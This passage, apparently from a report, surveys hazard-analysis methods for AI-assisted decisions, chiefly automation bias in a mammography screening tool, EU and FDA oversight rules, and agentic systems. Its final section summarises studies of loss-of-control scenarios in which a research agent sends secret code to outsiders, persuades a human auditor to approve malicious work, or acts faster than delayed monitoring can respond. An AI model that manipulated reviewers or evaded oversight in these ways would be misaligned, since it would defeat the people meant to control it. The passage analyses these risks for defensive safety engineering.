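Human reliability analysts have tested their predictions more than most analysts have. In Britain in the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 assessors to estimate error probabilities for tasks whose real error rates the researchers knew. The assessors used THERP, HEART or a related method, and about 72 per cent of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the real rate. That can be accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand error from a one-in-ten error. But it is of little use for the radiologist in the earlier example, who overlooks 40 per cent of the cancers that the tool misses, because any estimate from 4 to 100 per cent would be within a factor of ten.

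The NRC and its partners later compared analysts' predictions with the performance of control-room crews in simulators, first at Halden in Norway and then in the United States. The analyst teams' predictions differed considerably, even when the teams used the same method. None of this work concerned people who check the output of a modern AI system.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study of STPA at Google on the reliability of a service. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose discovery at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This suggests that the method can find important problems with modest effort. But the incidents had already happened, so knowledge of them may have influenced what the engineers looked for or how they judged the defects afterwards.

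A successful analysis can also prevent the errors that would have shown it was accurate. If the hospital hides the tool's marks until the radiologist has recorded her reading, the error the analysts predicted may never occur. Someone who later counts errors could conclude that the analysts were wrong.

### FMEA and STPA on the same system

*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) directly compares FMEA and STPA, with the same lead analyst applying both to a text-to-image system. The analyses used interviews with eight industry experts and workshops with artists. Each analysis of one part of the system took 10 to 12 hours.

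| Part of the system | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining several models into a product | 14 | 16 |
| A film-maker's use of the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals don't show that the methods are equally good. A failure mode and an unsafe control action are different units, several of the lists were deliberately incomplete, and the analyst chose which steps and control actions to examine. The same person also did both analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced the other.

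Both methods revealed that a filter for non-English text might delete new English words, including words that particular social groups use. Only STPA revealed problems between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send them to the product team too late. The STPA diagram included the teams as controllers, but the FMEA's list of steps did not include them.

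Neither list shows that the methods lead analysts to identify users' biases. In one FMEA entry, an artist selects images that could harm an audience. The analyst found the right user action but attributed it entirely to the technology, listing as causes safety filters that did not work as desired and challenges in training. Another cause could be that the artist assumed the filters had removed anything harmful and did not look carefully.

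Practitioners noticed a similar gap. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Participants liked the structure of both methods but said FMEA offers no systematic way to think about how people and the system interact. They thought STPA was better suited to this but harder to introduce, because it was less familiar and needed more training. Many wanted concrete evidence that it works before trying it. These were first impressions from interviews of about an hour, and no participant completed an analysis.

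### MammoBot: two methods with different tasks

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) combines two methods in the early design of MammoBot, a two-armed robot that supports women with reduced upper-body strength during a mammogram. Staff cannot hold the patient because of the radiation. The robot does not read the images, so the hazards concern movement, posture and the timing of the X-ray.

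The team first worked with radiographers, roboticists and people with limited mobility to draw the procedure as eight stages. They then used SHARD, the variant of HAZOP for software, to look for technical and procedural deviations. SHARD has five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. Under "early", for instance, the team considered that the arms might move before the system had confirmed the patient's posture.

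Stefanakos and colleagues used STPA only for unsafe actions by the radiographer or the patient. For example, a radiographer might approve a planned movement without reviewing the safety margins, or a patient might move before the robot has returned to its resting position. They also list seven common user errors that could occur at any stage, including over-trusting automation.

"Over-trusting automation" is by itself as vague as the biases that Hagiwara and colleagues listed as hazards, but the team also wrote requirements that an engineer can test. For example, the system must clearly show when an automated decision, such as its estimate of the patient's posture, is still provisional. A radiographer who sees this has a reason to wait, even if she tends to trust the robot too much.

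The analyses led the team to refine all 19 original requirements and add eight new ones. Stefanakos and colleagues credit 13 of these 27 changes to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. They conclude that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards.

The study can't confirm that conclusion, because the team gave the methods different tasks. The team found no technical faults with STPA because they didn't use it to look for any. A HAZOP team could also have applied "early" to the radiographer's approval and found that she might give it too soon. A fair test would need separate teams, each using one method on the whole procedure. The results also come from a modelled procedure, so nobody knows yet which of the errors will occur in a clinic.

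### The analysts' own biases

Analysts are subject to biases like those they study. Availability is the tendency to judge events as likely when examples come to mind easily. A team that has just read about a missed cancer will readily think of a radiologist who trusts the tool too much, and may forget the one who ignores it. Anchoring can begin with the first diagram. If it shows only the software and the screen, later suggestions will probably concern those too. Overconfidence leads a team to stop too soon, since a long table of hazards looks complete even when some are missing.

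The methods counter some of these tendencies. A HAZOP team that has discussed people putting MORE weight on the tool's marks must then discuss LESS, which brings up algorithm aversion. An STPA team starts from losses, so a recent incident has less influence on where it begins. But a method can also make overconfidence worse. Because STPA's four types of unsafe control action are complete, a team could wrongly conclude that it has thought of every cause.

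As a simple precaution, each team member can list hazards alone before the group meets. The team then merges the lists and uses their overlap to estimate roughly how many hazards are still missing. The overlap can't provide that estimate if everyone has heard the senior engineer's ideas first.

### When a language model writes the first draft

Increasingly, analysts can also get a first list of unsafe control actions from a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool in which an engineer enters a description of a system and its possible control actions, the software creates a table with a slot for every type of unsafe control action, and a language model fills the slots. This prevents anyone from skipping a slot. But if the engineer doesn't include "the radiologist gives the all-clear" among the control actions, the table will have no slots for it.

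Siddique collects several figures on the quality of such analyses. The best known, that 64 per cent of a model's answers contained useful information, comes from *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023). Diemert and Weber asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3, 78 questions about a water heater. At least some of the text was both correct and useful in 50 answers, and at least some was wrong in 46. Many answers therefore contained both. Counted by words, only 35 per cent of the text was correct and useful. The amount of wrong text rose with the water heater's complexity, from about 16 words per answer for the simplest version to 42 for the most complex.

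This result is almost no evidence of whether a language model can find hazards from users' biases. An automatic controller ran the heater, so there was no user. Diemert and Weber also supplied the dangerous event and the control action in each question, and the model only had to judge whether one could lead to the other.

Siddique also cites Qi and colleagues, who found that between 19 and 37 per cent of the HAZOP scenarios from four leading models were valid, and Charalampidou and colleagues, who found that about half of the unsafe control actions written by ChatGPT-4 needed correction by an expert. These models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. However, all these figures describe the quality of what the model wrote. They don't measure the share of real hazards it left out, which matters more to someone who uses the draft as a starting point.

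Results from other work are mixed. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), ChatGPT could not name any satellite hazard that met the definition in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, and listed component failures instead. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) found ChatGPT inadequate without human involvement, but possibly better than human experts when people design the collaboration carefully. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy. They tested their own software on existing analyses by engineers and researchers. A model that reproduces such analyses saves time, but agreement with them can't show that it would find what the analysts missed.

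Siddique's main concern is the person who reviews the draft. The "competence shadow" is the way an analyst's thinking narrows after they read an AI's analysis. Suppose a model drafts a hazard analysis of the screening tool and lists false marks, a frozen display and a lost network connection. The analyst checks each entry, corrects two and approves the table without asking what happens when a mark fails to appear. This time the analyst has made an error of omission through automation bias.

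Siddique turns this into a formula. Let h be the share of hazards that the analyst would find alone and m the share that the model finds. If the analyst reads the model's draft first, together they find:

m + (1 − m) × s × h

The factor s is the share of the analyst's own ability that remains after reading the draft. Siddique multiplies four values to get it:

| Effect on the analyst | Assumed share that remains |
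|---|---|
| The draft limits which kinds of failure she considers | 0.8 |
| She spends most of her effort checking entries and little looking for new ones | 0.3 |
| She drops some findings because the model didn't have them | 0.7 |
| Managers shorten the schedule because the draft took minutes | 0.6 |

The product is about 0.10. With h = 0.85 and m = 0.65, the pair find 68 per cent of the hazards, a fifth fewer than the analyst would find alone. If the draft did not influence her, they would find about 95 per cent.

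Siddique says that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering, so the example shows that a draft could make an analysis worse, but not how often or by how much. Siddique also states that the model would have to find at least 74 per cent of the hazards for the pair to match the analyst alone, but this is an arithmetic error, and the formula gives about 84 per cent.

Siddique proposes instead that the analyst finish her own list first and then ask the model what is missing. In the paper's example, this raises the result to 90 per cent. But the example leaves out the shorter schedule that Siddique includes when describing this workflow. If managers cut the analyst's time as severely as before, the result is about 67 per cent, almost the same as when she reads the draft first. A company that adopts this order of work also has to leave the analyst enough time for her own list.

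One argument for AI drafts is that the alternative is often no analysis at all. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that practitioners who build products with machine learning seldom try to anticipate hazards. Even an incomplete draft may be an improvement for a small company without a safety engineer, though a manufacturer with a good team has more to lose from using one.

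### The five approaches on one screening tool

The table compares the five approaches for the screening tool. It uses the earlier examples because no study has applied all five to one product.

| Approach | What it yields | What it is likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Constraints on the design, such as hiding the marks until the radiologist has recorded her reading | How often she relies on the marks, and false beliefs that the analysts don't think of | Trained analysts; 10 to 12 hours for each part of the system in *Beyond the ML Model* |
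| Guide words and FMEA | A broad list of deviations, including opposite ones such as too much and too little weight on a mark | The link between the tool's error and hers, which the detection score conceals | Several specialists in one room, or about the same hours as STPA for a single analyst |
| Human reliability analysis and bowties | An estimate of how many cancers both the tool and the radiologist miss, and which barrier helps most | Errors that nobody has put into the event tree | Readings with and without the tool, to estimate dependence |
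| Testing with users | Errors that real radiologists make on this screen, and how strongly they rely on it | Rare errors, and trust that grows over months | 12,000 readings in the test plan described earlier, or 200 hours at one minute each |
| FRAM | Combinations of ordinary events, such as late images, a full list and a software update | How likely each combination is, and biases that nobody knows to ask about | Time on site with the people who do the work |

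Some of these approaches depend on others. Testers have to suspect automation bias before they can choose images that reveal it, and a reliability analyst needs a list of errors before estimating their probabilities. STPA and guide words can supply those lists cheaply, and a test can then show which of the suspected errors matter. For a manufacturer that can afford only one workshop and one test, it is sensible to hold the workshop first, although no experiment has shown that this order prevents more harm than another.

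### A study that could settle the question

In a convincing test, many teams would analyse one AI product without knowing what went wrong with it, and researchers would score the teams' lists of hazards against the use errors that people made after its release. For the screening tool, researchers could choose a version that several hospitals have already used for a year and whose records are still unpublished. Because that year has passed, nobody would have to withhold a warning from patients to see whether the predicted error occurs.

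The researchers would randomly assign teams to methods and give every team the same documents, access to radiologists and number of hours. One group would discuss the product without a method, a comparison that Menon and Rainer's workshops lacked. Each method would need several teams, since one gifted analyst could otherwise decide the result.

Reviewers who don't know which team used which method would then compare the lists with the hospitals' records. An entry such as "radiologist shows automation bias" should not count, because it would fit almost any error. To count, an entry would have to name the action and the circumstances, for example that a radiologist who is behind schedule clears an image without enlarging the unmarked areas.

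Suppose the records contain 20 different use errors, and a team predicts 14 of them in a list of 40 entries. The team has found 70 per cent of the errors, and 35 per cent of its entries came true. If the teams without a method typically find 12, the method has added two, and the hospital can ask whether those two were harmful enough to justify the extra work. The remaining 26 entries may still be correct, because a serious error that happens once in ten years will probably not appear in one year of records.

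## Whether a human reviewer can count as a safeguard

After a team records a hazard, it has to say what will stop the hazard from causing harm. For AI systems, teams often write "a human checks the output" and analyze the hazard no further. This safeguard depends on somebody looking at the output and noticing when it is wrong. A team can use a staff schedule to show that somebody will look, but it is much harder to show that this person will notice errors.

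When a person reviews an AI's output, a HAZOP team may count the reviewer as a safeguard and close the hazard, while an STPA analyst keeps it open. A human reliability analyst estimates how often the reviewer also fails when the AI fails. A law can require a reviewer who adds little safety, because legislators may want one for other reasons, such as keeping people in charge of decisions.

### What EU law requires

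The EU AI Act gives companies a reason to write the entry. The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the current text of the rule on human oversight, which requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must aim to reduce the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

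The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Two people who look at the same match score can still make the same mistake, so the second adds less protection than if their mistakes were independent.

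Article 9 on risk management (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse throughout the system's life. A radiologist who trusts the screening tool too much is using it for its intended purpose, so her reliance belongs in the analysis even if nobody calls it misuse. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A provider could argue that this excludes risks from the hospital's hourly quota of images, but not risks from the screen layout.

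These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices

The later date would normally apply to the screening tool. A system already on the market by then is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The Omnibus did not change Articles 9 and 14, but it softened a related duty on training. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently and must only take measures to support that understanding.

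### A bias in someone else's head

It is unclear what a provider can do about the state of mind of another company's employee. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provider has the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, while the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the bias also depends on workload, training and how far staff answer for their decisions, which the deployer controls.

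Laux and Ruschemeier reject the reading that a provider can meet its duty just by putting a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A provider that never checks whether its warning works cannot know whether it meets that requirement. They also argue that deployers share the duty, reading Article 14 together with Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

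The opposing argument rests on the wording, which requires providers to enable awareness of the bias but doesn't require them to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that the text is weak on this point. Their reading fits the article's purpose better, since awareness alone does little. Even the physicians trained in AI in the Pakistani trial did worse when the advice contained errors. But no court can settle the matter before the duties apply.

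Enforcement would be difficult even on the stricter reading. One wrong decision does not prove automation bias, and re-enacting the work as an experiment is expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of decisions. In breast screening, a later diagnosis usually shows whether a decision was right, but often nobody knows the right answer. In one of their examples, a provider of hiring software considers a selection fair if women's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of men's. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75 per cent of the men's. A manager who approves the list may have deferred to the software or judged the selection fair under discrimination law, which relies less on such thresholds.

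The Act names no other cognitive bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that this could encourage overcorrection. A provider worried about fines might have its system cast doubt on every output. Staff would then reject some correct advice, harming the hospital and its patients.

They also note that a provider can declare that a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses is not high-risk, for example because it is not meant to influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The provider makes this judgement itself, so its claim that a human reviews the output can exempt the system from Article 14, whose rules are supposed to make that review work.

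Data protection law offers a more demanding standard. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a lender's final decision rested decisively on an automated score. If so, the decision counts as automated even when an employee has the power to decide otherwise. A hazard analyst likewise needs evidence of how much the reviewer actually influences the result.

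### Software that a clinician can check

In the United States, the possibility of human review helps to determine whether FDA regulates a program at all. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued earlier that month, which, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), had itself superseded the guidance of 2022. A program must meet four criteria:

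- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It enables her to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on the program.

The last criterion in effect sets out when a human reviewer counts as a safeguard. FDA recommends that developers describe the algorithm, its data and its validation in plain language, and that the program flag missing or unexpected patient data. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for one program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, but it would still oversee that program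 if the prediction were of a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours.

The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, the agency warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to rely too much on recommendations, especially when time is short.

FDA's criterion concerns what a professional is able to check, so a developer can meet it without showing that anyone does check. The physicians who used CORA could see its sources and still often changed a correct answer to a well-cited wrong one. An analyst therefore should not treat the exemption as evidence that review works. The screening tool does not qualify for the exemption anyway, because it analyses images.

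### Drivers, pilots and missile crews

Experience with cars, aircraft and weapons shows how human supervision of automation fails. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare three sets of cases in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They attribute automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation.

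Tesla's Autopilot controls steering and speed, but the driver has to supervise it. Shortly before the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, Tesla's president wrote that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He presumably understood the system better than most customers, so his inattention was not only due to a lack of information. The driver who died in that crash had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The US road safety agency later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part, and concluded that the design did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added more prominent alerts, additional checks and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The agency opened an investigation into that update four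 months later.

Although airline pilots are highly trained, Airbus sets hard limits that stop them from exceeding what the aircraft can safely do, while Boeing lets them override its warnings. Both approaches have good safety records, but both have failed. Boeing added software to stabilise the 737 Max but did not explain it properly to pilots. Two of the planes then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. US investigators examined both flights and a third on which the crew narrowly avoided a crash. Boeing had, in effect, counted the pilots as a safeguard when it classified the hazards, but on all three flights they did not respond as it had assumed.

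An Air France Airbus crashed in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew stalled the plane amid a flurry of alerts. Kahn and colleagues note the concern that automation had weakened the skills pilots need in such an emergency.

The last comparison is the most useful for an analyst, because the technology is nearly the same. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles. Either can fire without human input or leave the decision to a person. The two services differed in doctrine, training and staffing:

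- The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because ballistic missiles leave very little time. Critics said its training consisted of rote drills. In 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly fire incidents, two of which killed three people in total. In some of these incidents, the system was in a mode that required human approval, and an operator approved the wrong target.
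- The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each radar contact, even when AEGIS could do so itself, and taught them that the equipment might be faulty. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

The accidents show that an analyst who knows only the technology cannot tell how much a reviewer will contribute. Teaching people to distrust a machine does not solve the problem, since the *Vincennes* crew went wrong when the system was right. A few accidents, 15 years apart and in different wars, are not enough to show which approach is safer.

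### From design change to warning

Engineers rank risk controls by how little they depend on people paying attention every time. Article 9 sets a similar order. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for risks they cannot eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. The examples in the table are invented.

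| Rank | Type of control | Example for the screening tool | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change the design | The software refuses images of very dense tissue, where it misses many cancers, and sends them to two radiologists | The software misjudges how dense the tissue is |
| 2 | Add a barrier | A second radiologist reads every image without marks | She is in a hurry, or overlooks the same faint tumour |
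| 3 | Inform and train | The manual states which cancers the tool tends to miss | The radiologist forgets this on a busy day |

If the radiologist sees the marks as she reads and has only a warning to keep her from relying on them, the entry "a human checks the output" depends largely on the weakest type of control, even though it looks like a barrier. Tesla's update had the same weakness, although suspending inattentive drivers went further than a warning.

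The ranking is a rule of thumb. Airbus's limits are a design control, yet critics blamed heavy automation for eroding pilots' skills. A refusal rule that sends too many images to an overworked team could also do more harm than a good training course would. An analyst can use the ranking to decide what to consider first, but still has to test the result.

### Attempts to make reviewers better

Explanations are a popular remedy with a mixed record. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. They were right 73 per cent of the time without AI. The table shows how much different kinds of AI predictions changed their accuracy.

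| AI predictions | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations were images that highlighted what had influenced the AI. When the predictions were biased, the explanations recovered about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right.

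Displayed uncertainty can help people decide when to trust a system, but this may not lead to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), participants who saw the AI's confidence scores followed it more when the scores were high, but the scores didn't make people and AI together more accurate. A low score helps only if the person knows something the AI doesn't. Physicians may have such knowledge more often, which could be one reason the trial that showed them accuracy ratings found a benefit.

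Asking people to decide before they see the screening tool's advice may make them more likely to reject correct advice. For *Who Goes First?*, published in 2022, Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording a reading did not make the task take longer. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction supports the concern that hiding the tool's marks reduces automation bias but increases aversion to the AI's advice.

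Other designs force people to stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of these with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants had to wait for the AI's advice, decide before seeing it, or request it. They accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw ordinary explanations, but still accepted some. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and the designs helped mainly people who enjoy demanding thinking. The participants were choosing ingredients for meals, so a hospital cannot assume the same effect among its staff.

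Training seems to work better when people experience failures than when they only hear about them. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people operate a simulated process plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. This suggests that the radiologists would benefit more from practising on cancers the tool has missed than from another lecture on automation bias.

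None of these remedies deals with a reviewer who sees the problem but has other priorities. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the participants followed a discriminatory AI as often as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, but the participants' own biases still affected them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the study found they needed guidance on when to override the AI. Changing the AI did more to reduce bias than adding a person to check it, which fits the ranking of controls.

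### A test for crediting the reviewer

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well oversight works. An analyst can combine the two. Four conditions fit on a checklist, and the fifth requires a measurement:

- **Independent information.** The reviewer can reach a judgement from something other than the AI's output. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches because of faulty accounting software, a case that Kahn and colleagues also describe. Anyone who checked a shortfall only against the same accounts could not have found the fault.
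- **Time.** The schedule allows a full check at the busiest hour, a condition that people who approve the actions of AI agents may find especially hard to meet.
- **Authority.** The reviewer can reject the output without a penalty or a burdensome justification, and knows on what grounds to do so.
- **Competence.** The reviewer can do the task without the AI and knows where it tends to fail.
- **Measured performance.** In a test with seeded errors, the reviewer catches a known share of the AI's mistakes and accepts a known share of its correct output.

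The table applies the test to the two radiologists in the screening example. Some details of the clinic are new and equally invented.

| Condition | First radiologist, who sees the marks as she reads | Second radiologist, who reads without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Partly: she has the image, but the marks direct her attention | Yes, if she doesn't know her colleague's decision |
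| Time | Not on the busiest days | Not on the busiest days |
| Authority | Yes | Yes, through the procedure for disagreements |
| Competence | Qualified, but never hears which cancers the tool missed | Qualified, and doesn't use the tool |
| Measured performance | Catches 60 of every 100 cancers that the tool misses | Catches half of those that her colleague overlooks |

On these figures, if the tool misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, 20 women receive a wrong all-clear after both readings. A team that closes the hazard with "a radiologist checks every image" assumes that none will. A more careful team might use the first radiologist's general miss rate of 10 per cent and expect 5.

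The clinic could limit the number of images read per hour and hide the tool's marks until the first radiologist has recorded her reading. If she then read as well as she does alone, she would find 20 more of the cancers that the tool misses. But she might also dismiss more correct marks. The tool marks 900 cancers, so dismissing another 2.2% of them (20 of 900) would erase the gain. The clinic therefore has to measure both kinds of error before and after the change.

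The test also has to include enough seeded errors. A reviewer who catches all of 20 could still miss about one in seven in the long run. People are also usually more alert in a test than at work, so an analyst should credit the reviewer with catching no more than the share measured in the test.

Giving an untested reviewer no credit may be too strict when the analyst is estimating total harm. Few organisations have tested their reviewers, and even the radiologist who relies on the marks catches more than half of the tool's misses, so this rule could lead a hospital to reject a useful tool. Estimating total harm calls for a range of dependence levels instead. The rule is easier to defend when the analyst is deciding whether to close the hazard, because an open entry still allows the tool to be used while requiring the team to look for a design change or test the reviewer.

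Any credit given to the reviewer also expires when the conditions of the test change. A new version of the tool may miss different cancers, and a staff shortage can take away the time reviewers had during the test. The analyst should record the tool version, the screen design and the number of images reviewed per hour beside the reviewer's score, so that a later team can see when to repeat the test.

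## Chatbots and agents, whose users and uses are open-ended

The screening service can record which version of the tool it tested, on which screen and at what pace, but the maker of a general chatbot can't, because people use it for tasks as different as drafting a letter, asking whether two medicines are safe together, and writing software. Even a product for a single trade may lack a definite intended user. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience could direct the agent through complex work.

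Hazard analysis normally starts from an intended use and user. Some specialists therefore want developers to define a use before anyone looks for hazards. Others start from the people who control the system, whatever its task.

### Setting an operating envelope

OpenAI faced this problem early with Codex, a model that writes code. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) describes how the company assessed the risks, assuming that people would use such models through products like GitHub's Copilot assistant. The team based the hazard analysis on an evaluation of what the model could do. This took considerable effort because experts had to interpret and classify the model's output.

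OpenAI listed over-reliance as a hazard. A programmer who accepts plausible but faulty code makes the same kind of error as a radiologist who accepts a false mark. But the harm depends on what the code is for, since a rounding error that changes a score in a hobby game could change a dose in an infusion pump.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that analysts need an operating envelope before they can assess such harms. She takes the idea from self-driving cars, whose developers describe the conditions in which a car is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in a storm. Aviation authorities likewise approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements and have no procedure for "generic" vehicles. Khlaaf considers the risk assessment of general models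 "intractable" without an envelope because they have too many applications. She wants a separate assessment for each intended use.

Khlaaf's envelope covers the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system that could lead to harm, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the organisation's assets. The entry on people distinguishes nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors and being accountable for them. Khlaaf warns that being vague about the human's role hides risks. A person employed to take responsibility for errors may have neither the time nor the information to find them.

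For the question about medicines, an envelope might specify adults who ask in English about over-the-counter products for their own use. An analyst could then ask what such a person believes when the chatbot mentions no dangerous interaction. A usability engineer could recruit participants who fit the description.

Khlaaf's 17 example fields and nine human roles alone give the analyst 153 combinations to consider. She could reply that developers need to assess only the uses they intend to support, but users may not stay within those uses. A self-driving car can use a map to detect that it has left the highway, but a recipe chatbot may have no reliable way to tell that a question about grapefruit comes from someone whose heart medicine interacts with the fruit. An envelope of intended uses therefore protects users only if the product enforces it or the developer also assesses foreseeable uses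 outside it.

### Starting from the people in control

An STPA analyst can ask who must be able to stop or correct a system, and what that person needs to know, without listing every use. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* does this for an AI company whose research agent may be untrustworthy. The hazard is that the agent sends secret code to outsiders. Two of the loss scenarios concern human judgement:

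- The team in charge detects an attempt to send out code but delays the shutdown. It wrongly believes that it can safely finish urgent work under closer monitoring, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers.
- A human auditor approves a malicious piece of work because the agent has persuaded them that it is harmless. The designers assumed that auditors would resist manipulation, so they let the agent communicate with the same auditor repeatedly and provided no second check.

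The screening tool has no equivalent of the second scenario, because it can mislead the radiologist only through its marks, not by arguing with her. The company could rotate its auditors or remove the agent's comments from the material they see.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) lists prompts for analysing systems in which a person controls an AI. The person may overestimate the AI and rely on it for a task beyond its abilities, which resembles automation bias. They may also underestimate it and choose safeguards that are too weak. A correct belief about its abilities can become wrong when the AI is updated.

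Organisations can make the radiologist's mistake on a larger scale. Barrett and colleagues describe how they may relax safeguards after a period without accidents, when they may just have been lucky. People also have to predict an AI's behaviour if it acts faster than they can react, and their predictions may be poor.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines this delay in a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. The company uses coding agents internally, and staff review suspicious activity about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. In that time, an agent that had moved on to another task would run 300 more commands at ten a minute. The paper proposes that the system slow the agent down or hold back its output until oversight catches up.

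Carlucci and colleagues also used FRAM to look for problems that arise in normal work. A coding agent delivers its code with an explanation, which the human reviewer reads before or alongside the code. The reviewer then tends to confirm the stated purpose instead of evaluating the code independently. The researchers think this anchoring affects careful reviewers too, so more time would not solve it. A company could have reviewers write down what the code does before they see the explanation, although experience with radiologists suggests that the reviewers might then reject more good code.

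These scenarios are plausible, but nobody has confirmed them inside a company. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and did not rank the hazards by likelihood. They used a language model to draft about 250 loss scenarios and another instance to group them into types, and they warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. Some of their constraints are also vague. An inspector can test their rule that an agent may have only the permissions its task requires, but their requirement for "effective independent verification" of the agent's output doesn't define "effective".

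These analysts disagree with Khlaaf less than they first appear to, because they leave the agent's exact task open but specify where it works, who controls it and what it can reach. Barrett and colleagues likewise tried their prompts on a specific imaginary case, an intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chats. Someone who uses a chatbot alone at home has no auditor or security team, so the analysis has to concentrate on that person's beliefs.

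### What chatbot users believe

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining how a system works corrects users' beliefs, in a study of 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Each wrote a cover letter under time pressure with an assistant that suggested sentences, some with planted spelling or grammar errors. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a version that also explained how it produced its suggestions.

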